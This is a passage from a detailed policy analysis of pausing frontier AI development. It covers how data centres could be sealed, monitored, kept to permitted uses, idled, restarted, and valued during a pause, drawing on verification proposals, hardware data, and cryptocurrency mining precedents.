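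Sealing in place avoids most of these disputes, since the owner keeps possession and can keep its existing insurance if the insurer agrees. But if a coolant pipe leaks behind a sealed door, the owner will blame the inspectors for any delay in opening it. The rules would have to let staff break a seal in an emergency, with cameras recording what they do and inspectors checking the chips before resealing the door.

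## Could data centers stay powered for permitted uses?

An idle campus earns nothing, so several proposals would leave the chips on and restrict what they do. The owner of the reference campus could keep renting out computing power for permitted uses, and people could keep using the AI services they have. But inspectors would need to know what half a million chips were computing. Today, inspectors with free access to the site could probably rule out a very large training run, but not a small one.

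### What the proposals would permit

A government listing permitted uses would probably start with approved models that serve customers and the filters that screen their requests. Safety research would come next, since a pause is largely meant to gain time for it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) would also allow some training with small budgets or in narrow, safe fields. A model that reads X-rays might qualify.

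The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues allows all of this within its limits on training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses Plan A, a five-year pause from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under the plan, each country would declare its computing power, let inspectors count its chips, and train models only in audited clusters. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by a single company. The company would define the pause for itself, move staff to product work and safety, and resume training if nobody followed. The "hardwired" pause, described below, relies on new chips.

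| Proposal | What could continue | What would stop |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Existing models, training below 10^22 operations, monitored training up to 10^24 | Larger training runs, research towards superintelligence |
| Plan A | Safety research, training in audited clusters | Progress in AI capabilities |
| Hardwired pause | Approved models on inference-only chips | Production of chips used for training |
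| Larsen and Dean's reallocation | Customer services, safety work, some capabilities research | Capabilities research above a cap |
| One company's pause | Product and safety work | Its frontier training, perhaps all its capabilities research |
| Buterin's soft pause | Anything, on the remaining 1 to 10 percent of computing power | Everything on the rest |

Safety research is the hardest of these uses to define. Researchers need to run advanced models and sometimes retrain them, and what they learn can make the next model more capable as well as safer.

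### How inspectors could tell inference from training

In a large training run, every chip must share its results with the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. Inference can run on a much smaller group of chips that receives a question and returns text.

Scher and Thiergart suggested using this difference. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a slow connection to everything else. If the group produces a million tokens (pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each, it needs to send out only 4 megabytes a second. To take part in training a model with a trillion parameters, it might have to send 2 terabytes at every step. That would take nearly six days at 4 megabytes a second, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could impose such limits with minor changes to existing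 equipment, and that inspectors wouldn't need to see the operator's code.

Slowing connections looks like the best method for a pause that has to start soon, but it has drawbacks. Services that produce video need faster connections than those that produce text. Also, 128 of the reference campus's chips, working alone at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about three months. Slow connections would therefore stop a frontier training run but not every run the draft forbids. Barnett also warns that better ways of training across separate clusters would require inspectors to monitor smaller clusters.

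Inspectors could also check the operator's records. The operator would log every job, and inspectors would rerun a random sample in a data center that both sides trusted and compare the results. If the results matched, the operator could argue that the logged work left too few chip-hours for a forbidden run. The reference campus has about 4.4 billion chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 of them, or one in 16,000. If inspectors divided the year's work into equal slices, they would have to rerun about 47,000 slices for a 95 percent chance of catching that run if it were logged under a false label. For a run a thousand times larger, 46 slices would be enough. Scher and Thiergart called the trusted data center "a tall order" and listed it among the projects that governments would have to start early.

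Inspectors could also use electrical measurements. Scher and Thiergart had doubts about power use as evidence, but thought it might work if inspectors first had temporary access to the code and could record known jobs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200. The recordings cover training, inference and work unrelated to AI, and some of the training is hidden in work declared as serving a model. Monitoring a whole campus would be harder, because if each of its 500,000 chips caused one false alarm a year, inspectors would have almost 1,400 to investigate every day.

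Checks built into the chips are further from being ready. A secure processor beside each chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, but engineers would first have to build and install it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. Mechanisms that enforce a rule seem to lag behind those that monitor it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), a paper on slowing chips down instead of switching them off, describes most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals that engineers couldn't yet build. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) presents a design for licences built into the chip's circuits, but leaves restricting the chip to approved models for future work.

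For now, verification depends mostly on inspectors who can walk through the building, count the chips and look at the cables. Scher and Thiergart thought such access could often make up for missing technology. It requires a government willing to let foreign inspectors in and companies willing to let them near valuable secrets.

Even good monitoring gives less warning when the chips are on. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 proposal, would model a pause on the old Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. A sealed campus might need a day to start its first racks, while a campus already serving customers might need only hours to start training. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that the warning time also shrinks if the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. At 3.3-fold growth a year, if a violator used the same share of its chips, a forbidden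 run that would take 110 days at the start of the pause would take about ten days two years later.

### The hardwired pause

Chips that could run models but not train them would remove much of this problem. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) sets out a plan built on such chips. David Krueger developed the plan with a team of 26 researchers. He is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI.

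Factories would stop making chips used for training and instead make inference-only chips, which would replace the existing ones and run only approved models. A thief, a smuggler or a government that seized the chips could use those models but couldn't develop stronger ones. To do so in secret, a government would have to hide many old chips or make new ones that can train models. Krueger says the team's analysis suggests that authorities could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of existing chips, and that the plan would work "without trusting China or tanking the U.S. economy".

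At the end of 2026, 0.1 percent of the world's computing power would be about 50,000 H100-equivalents. A government that hid that much in one place could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in about 14 hours. In a year, though, it could do only as much computing as the reference campus does in two weeks. This would seriously breach a strict ban, but it probably wouldn't be enough to win a race against countries that resumed training openly.

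The 99.9 percent estimate seems optimistic. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may have left no records and that governments may keep inspectors out of military data centers. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for targeting chip factories because, unlike data centers, they are not easy to hide. But Barnett also says that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI computing power, so the estimate is easier to believe as a share of computing power than as a share of individual chips. Secret chip manufacturing is a smaller worry for now, since *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also concludes that hidden factories can't make frontier chips.

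Many companies already make chips for inference. OpenAI has one for its own use, called Jalapeño (Roach 2026, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use*). But a chip that is good at inference may still be able to train models. One way to make a chip less capable of training is to build the model into it. The startup Taalas has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Its HC1 card draws about 200 watts and produces roughly 17,000 tokens a second for one user, according to *Hardwired*, a newsletter post. If the silicon needed grew in proportion to the model, a trillion-parameter model would take 125 of these chips.

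Such a chip can't receive a new set of weights. To make chips for another model, Taalas changes two of about 100 layers in the design, which takes roughly two months, according to *AI baked into silicon*. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, the chips' owners might have to replace them or add protection around them. Obsolescence might worry owners less. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), sceptics expected Google's specialized chips to become outdated quickly, but they didn't. Unlike an HC1, those chips can be programmed to run new models, but this difference would matter less during a pause, because approved models would rarely change.

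Replacing the world's chips would take longer than Buterin's pause is meant to last. Even with a finished design and 2026's production rate of about 35 million H100-equivalents a year, factories would need about 17 months to replace the 50 million in use with inference-only chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that new hardware takes years to arrive and longer to displace installed chips. A full replacement might therefore take three years or more, and the old chips would have to be switched off or monitored in the meantime. Replacement suits Krueger's goal of an indefinite moratorium better than a pause of one or two years.

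The replacement would cost $1.4 trillion at the reference campus's price of $28,000 per H100-equivalent, though chips specialized for inference might do the same work for less. At the same $28,000 price, the industry bought almost $1 trillion of chips in 2026. If buyers spent the money on replacement instead of growth, chip sales might not fall, which gives some support to Krueger's claim about the economy. The owners would still lose working chips that they had often bought on credit.

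### How much service would a cut leave?

Banning only training would leave more computing power for customers, while a deep cut in the number of running chips would leave much less. The size of either change depends on how the industry now divides its computing power between training and inference, and the published figures aren't very good. Normal Computing's *AI inference needs new hardware* cites the consultancy Deloitte's figures, which put inference at a third of AI computing power in 2023 and half in 2025, with two thirds projected for 2026. Knight (2026), in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, gives the same share for 2026, citing Positron AI, which sells inference servers.

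Both figures probably overstate what customers use, because inference also includes the huge number of attempts a model makes at its tasks during reinforcement learning. The customers' share may be far smaller at a leading developer. In Larsen and Dean's example company, services and their safeguards use 23 percent.

The table shows how much of the existing service could continue if all the remaining computing power went to customers.

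| Computing power used by services before the cut | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (Larsen and Dean's example) | All, with over half the remainder to spare | 43% | 4% |
| 50% (Deloitte, 2025) | All, with nothing to spare | 20% | 2% |
| 67% (Deloitte's projection for 2026) | 75% | 15% | 1.5% |

A 50 percent cut would mostly affect research, but a 90 percent cut would take away more than half of existing services even on the most favourable assumption.

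How much revenue a campus kept under a ban on training would depend on the same shares. The reference campus would keep $8 billion of its $12 billion a year if two thirds of its income came from inference, but less than $3 billion, until it found new customers, if only 23 percent did. If demand for AI services grew as fast as the stock of chips did in 2026, customers would fill a spare third of the campus's capacity in about four months, but filling a spare 77 percent would take well over a year. Demand might grow more slowly, however, once models stopped improving.

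### Who would get the remaining capacity?

The simplest way to ration the remaining computing capacity is to let prices rise. Companies already respond to the cost of AI. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a June 2026 survey by the bank UBS in which 60 percent of companies were limiting their spending on AI. A 90 percent cut would put them under far more pressure to economize. If only 15 percent of existing service remained and customers as a group spent as much as before, the rental price of an accelerator would rise from $2.70 an hour to about $18. Owners whose chips stayed on would make enormous profits, while the other owners would earn nothing. A government could tax those profits, but it would have to act quickly.

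Allocating computing power by price would also give a bank's trading desk more of it than a rural hospital. A government could instead issue licences for a set number of chip-hours, and perhaps let holders trade them. Officials would then have to judge many applications from people who all considered their work essential. Federal approval of models, as in Sanders and Casar's bill, wouldn't solve this, because it determines which models may run, not who may use them.

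Electricity companies use priority lists when power runs short, but these lists can easily miss something. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, utilities cut power to natural gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical. Less gas then reached the power stations, which made the shortage worse. A list for AI would have similar gaps, since a hospital may not know which of its suppliers depend on a model in an outside data center. The armed forces would also seek exemptions, which Buterin particularly wanted to avoid. A workable compromise might be to reserve a small share of the permitted capacity for emergency and medical services and auction the rest, after drawing up and testing the list before the pause.

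### When existing models are the danger

Permitting some uses saves money only if the permitted models are safe to run. Barnett would allow inference on existing systems because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. He also applies that term to models that could substantially help develop a dangerous successor.

Once somebody trains such a model, a ban on training is no longer enough. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have to monitor small clusters as well as large campuses. A government that deleted the model couldn't prove to another that it had destroyed every copy, because the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. If the model could do AI research, it could find better algorithms through inference alone, so progress might continue on a campus that never broke the training rules.

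Barnett first proposes monitoring inference too, either by looking for forbidden work such as designing biological weapons or by checking that chips run only approved models. If governments don't trust those checks, they could demand to see everything that runs on the chips. As a last resort, he would turn the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they have no power. That would give up the economic benefits of inference, and a reference campus that earns two thirds of its income from inference would lose another $8 billion a year in revenue.

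The inference that OpenAI halted after the Hugging Face break-in involved only its most advanced models. A government might similarly permit older models with a long safety record and forbid the newest. But ordinary chips that can run the old models can usually run the new ones too, so inspectors would again need a reliable way to tell which models were running.

Barnett concludes that it would be far cheaper never to train a dangerous model. This is a problem for the soft pause, which Buterin would save for a critical moment. By then, developers may already have trained the models that make permitted uses unsafe.

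## What happens to a data center that stands idle, and how is it restarted?

If no remaining use of the chips is safe enough to permit, the reference campus has to stand idle. Staff could leave the servers on without work, turn them off but keep the building's cooling, ventilation and alarms running, or mothball the site by draining and preserving the equipment so that it survives long disuse.

For a pause of one or two years, turning off the servers and keeping the building running looks best for a large campus. Mothballing might save another $20 million a year at most, but it could delay the restart by months, and each month of delay costs the owner $1 billion in revenue. Nobody seems to have published an account of a large AI cluster that stood unused for a year, so the evidence comes from manufacturers' storage limits, measurements of running clusters, and two occasions when cryptocurrency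 miners had to stop.

### Power, staff and restart times

| Reference campus | Servers on, no work | Servers off, building running (cold) | Mothballed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling loops | Running | Full, with pumps run regularly | Drained and filled with nitrogen |
| Power | 250 to 400 megawatts | 5 to 20 megawatts | 1 to 3 megawatts |
| Electricity per year | $160 million to $260 million | $3 million to $13 million | $2 million or less |
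| Staff, all shifts | 150 to 300 | 60 to 100 | 20 to 40 |
| First racks working | Minutes | About a day | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Most of the campus working | Hours to a few days | 3 to 6 weeks | 3 to 6 months |

The staff numbers are guesses, and so are the power figures for the cold and mothballed campuses. The power figure for servers left on has better evidence. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) reports that an H100 accelerator draws a little over 70 watts when idle and 695 watts in a heavy benchmark. Power use falls less in the equipment around the accelerator. Two ordinary servers tested in *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) drew 54 and 66 percent of their maximum power when idle.

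*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) roughly estimates that a whole H100 server draws 2 to 3 kilowatts when idle. The highest average draw in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) was 7.8 kilowatts, for a server with eight H100s that was training a model. Together these suggest that an idle server uses 25 to 40 percent of its working power. The table assumes that Blackwell racks behave similarly and that cooling power falls in proportion.

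Operators would also need to close their programs. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 GPUs at a university for a month. The L40S GPUs drew about 110 watts each while a program was loaded but idle, and 35 watts once it ended. Power was still high after a program had sat idle for 34 minutes. Their figures imply about 220 watts for a Blackwell B200 with an idle program loaded, so leaving models loaded across the reference campus would take 110 megawatts for the accelerators alone.

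Leaving the servers on suits a pause of days or weeks, like the two at OpenAI. During a longer pause, leaving them on would make cheating easy, because 70 racks running in secret need only about 8 megawatts, which an inspector could hardly notice on a meter showing 300 megawatts. If all the other servers were off, the same racks might double the reading.

### Keeping the cooling loops clean

Disuse can probably damage the liquid cooling system more than any other part. A pump sends coolant through very narrow channels in metal blocks on the chips, called cold plates, and then to a heat exchanger. Corrosion can make this loop leak. Rust, scale or biological growth can block the channels.

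Many new racks use PG25, a mixture of about 25 percent propylene glycol with water and chemicals that slow corrosion. Microbes may grow if the glycol falls below about 25 percent, according to *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, a draft by Yaroch and Miller for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. The draft recommends checking the fluid's glycol concentration, acidity and appearance every quarter, and sending a sample to a laboratory every year. The sample should contain less than 2 parts per million of dissolved copper or iron. A cold campus could continue these tests. It could also run the pumps for a few hours each week, which would keep the chemicals mixed and might reveal leaks early.

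Loops filled with treated water need more care. IBM's *Water cooling system specification and requirements* warns that pitting, corrosion that eats small holes into metal, typically makes copper tubes leak after around two years. Fungi can block the cold plates even when water tests find none. IBM calls for quarterly bacteria tests and for loops to be stored dry and filled with nitrogen to keep out air and moisture.

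Draining a loop halfway would be the worst choice, because wet metal corrodes in air. Yaroch and Miller say that after the final flush of new pipes, workers should add the coolant within 24 hours or fill the pipes with nitrogen and seal them. They allow 72 hours if the loop contains only stainless steel, rubber and plastic, so the longer limit doesn't apply to racks with copper cold plates. Juniper's *Leakage Maintenance for the QFX5250 Switch* similarly tells users to flush a leaking network switch, dry it and refill it with nitrogen before sending it back. Crews mothballing a campus would have to finish each loop before starting the next.

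Draining the coolant protects against frost. Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* for a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips allow storage from −40°C to 70°C when the rack's cooling system contains nitrogen, but only at 5°C or above when it contains water. For PG25, a coolant made of water and 25% propylene glycol, Lenovo gives the lower limit as both 10°C and 14°F, but 14°F is −10°C. The colder figure is probably right, because PG25 freezes at between −10°C and −13°C.

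Mistakes may not show up at once. ASHRAE, the American engineering society that sets much of the industry's guidance on cooling, recently issued a bulletin on liquid cooling loops. According to StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong*, it describes faults that are invisible at startup but cause damage months later. A campus could therefore pass its restart tests and still lose hardware the following year.

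### Damp, batteries, fuel and fibre

A server without power cools to the temperature of the hall and loses the heat that kept it dry. Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* for a GB200 server allow 5°C to 45°C with the power off, and 8 to 90 percent humidity in storage as long as no water condenses. Nvidia sets similar limits for a liquid-cooled network switch, at 5°C to 60°C and 10 to 90 percent. Condensation is a bigger danger than the temperature itself. If air at 25°C and 60 percent humidity enters a hall where the metal is at 15°C, water will condense on the metal. An idle gigawatt campus might therefore need heaters in winter and dehumidifiers for much of the year.

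Lithium-ion batteries lose a few percent of their charge each month, and one that runs down too far may be unsafe to recharge. Lead-acid batteries need recharging about every six months. Untreated diesel keeps for roughly six months to a year before water and microbes spoil it. Operators normally run their generators every month. If an authority disabled the generators to stop anyone restarting the campus, it would have to let staff test them under supervision, or the owner would face an overhaul later.

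Large transformers deteriorate less if they stay connected to the grid, which keeps their oil warm and dry. Keeping them connected might use 1 or 2 megawatts. If the utility disconnects them, engineers have to test the oil and insulation before switching them back on. A ruined transformer could delay the restart more than anything else on the site. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a new one at about 128 weeks in 2025.

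Optical links use lasers to turn electrical signals into light, which carries data between racks. The lasers don't wear out while off, but dust on a connector can spoil a link, so staff should leave the cables plugged in and cap any open ends. Moving the racks into storage would expose hundreds of thousands of connectors, which is another reason to seal the racks where they stand.

### What to save, and what expires

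The most valuable data on the campus takes up little space. To resume training a trillion-parameter model, engineers need its weights and the running averages that the training software keeps for each parameter, around 13 terabytes in all. Copying that over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes under 20 minutes. Staff would also save customers' data, source code, encryption keys, every switch's settings, a map of the cabling, and a list of parts that were already faulty. They can do all of this during an orderly shutdown but not after an emergency power-off.

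None of the data should be stored only on flash drives, because flash memory holds data as electrical charge, which leaks away when the power is off. JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, requires business drives to retain data without power for three months at 40°C, and consumer drives for a year at 30°C, according to VAST Data's *Risk of Data Retention on Solid State Devices Stored Without Power*. Dell's *PowerEdge* explains that the three-month minimum applies to drives at the end of their rated life. A letter to Intel's customers, Chang (2013), *Intel Datacenter SSD User-Data Retention Capability*, rated two of the company's drives at five years if they had seen little use. Most data on a cool campus would probably survive a year, but it would be foolish to depend on that.

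IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* recommends turning a system on for at least two weeks after every two months off. On a sealed campus, staff would have to break the seals about five times a year and run the servers for two weeks each time. Copying the data to hard disks or tape would be much simpler. Each tray of four accelerators has four flash drives for temporary copies and one for starting the operating system, according to Nvidia's user guide for the DGX GB200 rack (2025), so the reference campus has 625,000 of these drives. Staff can erase them and reinstall the software later, but some drives may still fail. Dell warns that long periods without power can cause faults on restart.

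Contracts and credentials continue to expire while the machines are off. Certificates that prove a server's identity to the public internet have lasted at most 200 days since March 2026, and the limit falls to 100 days in March 2027. Many server warranties run for three years from delivery, so a two-year pause would use up most of one. Neglecting the coolant could also void a warranty. Lenovo, for example, makes water quality a condition of warranty and support. A manufacturer might stop updating a chip's firmware, the basic software built into it, or let a repair contract lapse. A pause law could extend warranties and support by the length of the pause, but somebody would have to pay the manufacturers for it.

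Laws can't preserve a workforce so easily. Engineers who know the quirks of a particular campus would find other jobs within months. The owner could pay a core group to stay. Keeping 100 people at $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, which is less than the campus's daily revenue when it is running.

### Restarting, step by step

A restart begins with the electricity supply. The operator agrees with the utility on how fast demand will rise. Engineers test the transformers, breakers and safety relays, and then the batteries and generators.

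Cooling has to work before any server starts, since a modern accelerator without coolant would overheat within seconds. In Nvidia's rack, liquid cools the processors while fans cool the network cards and drives, so both systems have to be ready. On a campus that has been shut down, staff would test the coolant, change the filters, let out trapped air and check for leaks. Yaroch and Miller want the coolant to circulate for at least 30 minutes during the leak check.

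A mothballed campus needs much more work at this stage. Crews would flush the pipes through finer and finer filters, from 50 microns down to 5. Each filter takes a few hours to a day. Then they would refill the loops and check the glycol again, because leftover water dilutes it. If each loop serves ten racks, the reference campus has 700 loops. Twenty crews taking two days per loop would need ten weeks.

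Staff can then turn on the racks, a row at a time. They would install a year or two of missed security updates and renew certificates before connecting anything to the internet. They would then burn in each rack by running it at full load for a day or two, so that weak parts fail during testing instead of during a customer's job.

Network tests come last. They start within a rack, then move to groups of racks, and finally cover the whole cluster. They matter because one faulty GPU or one communication error can interrupt an entire training run, as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes. Links fail even in a network in constant use. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a report from Alibaba that 0.057 percent of the links between its servers and their nearest switches failed each month. Nvidia's rack has one main network link per accelerator, so at that rate about 285 links would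 fail each month at the reference campus.

The fastest published start of a large cluster is probably that of xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Nvidia said in October 2024 that training there began 19 days after the first rack arrived, and that the whole 100,000-GPU facility took 122 days to build. The hardware was new, and its suppliers gave the project their full attention. The reference campus has five times as many accelerators, but they are already in place. If crews could test 250 racks a day, they would finish all 7,000 in four weeks. Restarting 36 such campuses at once would take longer, because they would compete for the same engineers and spare parts.

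### How many parts would fail?

Accelerators fail often even in normal use. While training Llama 3 in 2024, Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs or their memory caused 220 of them. If each of those had required a new chip, Meta would have replaced about 9 percent of the cluster's accelerators a year. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 30 minutes, and *From Detection to Recovery* cites the same estimate.

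*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's own AI clusters had hardware failures at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many needed repair by the vendor. At that rate, the 125,000 trays on the reference campus would have 2,500 to 6,250 failures a month. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) examines two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover failures.

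All these figures are for machines in use. An unpowered chip avoids most of the heat and electrical stress that wear chips out, so it should age more slowly. But when cold equipment heats up, its metal and plastic expand, which can break weak joints, and seals may have dried out. If 1 to 5 percent of the reference campus's accelerators didn't work after the pause, the owner would need 5,000 to 25,000 replacements, costing $350 million to $1.75 billion at the campus's hardware price of $70,000 per accelerator. If every failure were in a different tray and two people could swap a tray in an hour, 100 technicians would need between two weeks and three months. Meanwhile, the owner could rent out the racks that worked.

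The owner should buy spares before the shutdown, because Nvidia replaces its designs every year or two and a new model may not fit an old rack. Those newer models also reduce the market value of the old equipment, and that loss could easily exceed the cost of all the repairs.

### China's mining ban and Ethereum's switch

Cryptocurrency mining equipment worth billions of dollars has lost its normal work overnight at least twice. Miners run computers that make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and they earn coins when they succeed. Analysts measure this computing power in guesses per second, called the hashrate.

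China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. The world's hashrate fell by 38 percent that month, roughly China's share before the crackdown (Rauchs, *Geographic shift*, University of Cambridge, 2021). Some miners had left before the ban, and China's share had already dropped from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*).

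Many of the machines went abroad. Between April and August 2021, the United States' share of the world's hashrate rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent, Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent, and Russia's from 6.8 to 11 percent. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows that the world total had almost recovered by 21 December, less than six months after its lowest point. New machines must account for part of the recovery, so it doesn't prove that all the Chinese ones went back into use. Kazakhstan's grid struggled to supply the new miners, and after repeated power cuts the government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones.

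Others never left China. Reported Chinese mining fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 percent of the world's total in September. The Cambridge Centre doubted that anyone could build so much hidden capacity in a month. It thought many miners had kept working throughout and disguised their location until they felt safe. They used small, scattered sites, often with off-grid electricity.

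After years of warnings, Ethereum switched on 15 September 2022 to a method of confirming transactions that doesn't need mining, and its miners lost their work. Hashrate Index (2022) estimated that they had been using about $8 billion of hardware, less than a quarter of what the reference campus's chips cost. Most of it was GPUs, which can do other work.

*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) traced where the computing power that had mined Ethereum went. At the peak, which lasted only a few days, at least 41 percent of it was mining other cryptocurrencies. After more than five months, 12 percent was still mining them, although a unit of mining work earned only about an eighth of what it had earned on Ethereum. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, switched their GPUs to AI and scientific computing, and both reported heavy losses. *The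 Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022), a post on DSHR's Blog, estimated that cryptocurrency's total carbon emissions fell by only about 35 percent, because miners diverted most of the electricity to Bitcoin.

AI clusters would be harder to move than cryptocurrency mining machines. A mining machine works alone and needs little more than a power socket, a fan and an ordinary internet connection, so its owner can truck it to a shed and restart it there. A rack of Nvidia Blackwell chips needs liquid cooling and a heavy-duty power supply, and is of limited use for training a large model unless many others are beside it. If one country idled its AI data centers, owners would need a long time to find suitable halls abroad, and if every major country did so, they would have no legal place to move their clusters.

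But owners would also be more tempted to run idle AI chips than idle mining machines. Ethereum's miners kept going for an eighth of their former income, whereas the rental price of an accelerator could rise more than sixfold after a 90 percent cut in supply. In China, miners kept operating in secret for a smaller reward, even under a government with wide powers to stop them. A few AI racks beside a remote hydroelectric dam might escape notice in the same way, though a gigawatt campus could not.

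## How much value do AI chips lose while they are idle?

An accelerator that spends a year in a sealed rack should come out in nearly the same condition, but it will probably be worth less because better chips will have gone on sale and customers will pay less for an hour on the old one. Over a two-year pause, the reference campus's $35 billion of chips could lose less than $1 billion or about $18 billion in value, depending mostly on whether anyone else was installing new chips.

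### Wear, obsolescence and demand

Wear and obsolescence both build up with time. If the chips are worth *V*₀ when the pause begins, their value after *T* years is

*V* = *V*₀ × exp(−(*w* + *o*)*T*)

Here *w* is the yearly rate of wear and *o* is the yearly rate of obsolescence, the value chips lose because better ones come out. Under this formula, the chips lose the same fraction of their remaining value every year. If *w* + *o* is 0.20, for example, they lose 18 percent of their value in the first year and 18 percent of what is left in the second.

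Idling prevents most wear, but AI chips wear out slowly even in use. Technicians on the Delta supercomputer replaced only six cards, which works out at 0.36 percent a year for its A100s, the generation before the H100, and 0.82 percent a year for its H100s. The H100 rate is based on just two replacements, but even several times that rate would be low. Meta's interruptions while training Llama 3 imply a rate of 9 percent a year, which is far too high because, as *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) explains, a restart fixes most memory errors.

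Pumps, cables and drives probably fail more often than accelerators, so the estimates below use a *w* of 0.03 for a running campus and 0.01 for an idle one. Both numbers are guesses. At those values, a year idle would save the reference campus at most $700 million in wear.

A chip becomes obsolete whether or not it is running. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's Azure had retired the V100 after eight years. According to Zeoli, neither company retired its chips because they had stopped working.

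The formula leaves out rental demand, which changes irregularly. A shortage can make a chip worth more at three years old than it was at two, and a glut can lower its value. So *V* is the value of the chips if demand relative to supply is the same after the pause as before.

### The dispute over useful lives

Companies report book depreciation in their accounts, not economic depreciation, which is the fall in what a chip can earn or sell for. They choose a useful life for their servers and usually charge an equal share of the cost against profit each year. For the reference campus's chips, that charge would be $5.8 billion a year with a six-year life and $11.7 billion with a three-year life.

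| Company | Life of servers in its accounts | Latest known change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Raised from 4 to 6 years in July 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 years in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Raised from 5 years in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers, 6 for others | Cut from 6 years for some in January 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 years in 2023 |

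Microsoft (2026) gives its range of useful-life estimates in its latest annual report, and Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* traces the change. *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem* (Elder, 2026) reports that Amazon is the only large cloud company to have shortened its estimate since 2020. Lengthening the estimate can raise reported profits a great deal, and doing so added about $3 billion to Alphabet's expected earnings for 2023.

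Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that these lives are too long. Nvidia releases new chips every 12 to 18 months, and he thinks each generation loses its economic value well before the accounts show it. He called understating depreciation in this way "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that the industry could understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, as Duprey (2026) reports in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*.

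The companies answered that their old chips are still busy. In August 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". Alphabet's head of infrastructure had already said that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued on 18 November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026).

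Rajgopal, an accounting professor, doesn't think a working chip proves that the accounts are right. A chip may be worth a lot to the company using it and much less to a buyer. It may also be worth less than its book value because new hardware could do the same work for less money. Zeoli accepts a six-year life but objects to charging the same depreciation every year, since chips earn most of their money early.

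Zeoli's example is an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. At the rents of the time, it would have earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it then earned $12,000 a year for three more years, half of its six-year total would have come in the first two. A two-year pause that began on delivery day, while competitors kept working, could have cost the owner half of the chip's lifetime earnings.

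The world's stock of AI computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year, so about 70 percent of the computing power idled in a pause would be in chips less than a year old.

The owner would have to keep recording depreciation during a pause, because temporarily idle equipment still counts as in use under accounting rules. It might also have to write down the value of the campus. Rajgopal explains that American rules require a write-down when the total cash a company expects from using and eventually selling the equipment falls below book value. Cash counts in full however late it is expected, so a pause with a firm end date might not force a write-down, but an open-ended one probably would.

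### What older chips rent and sell for

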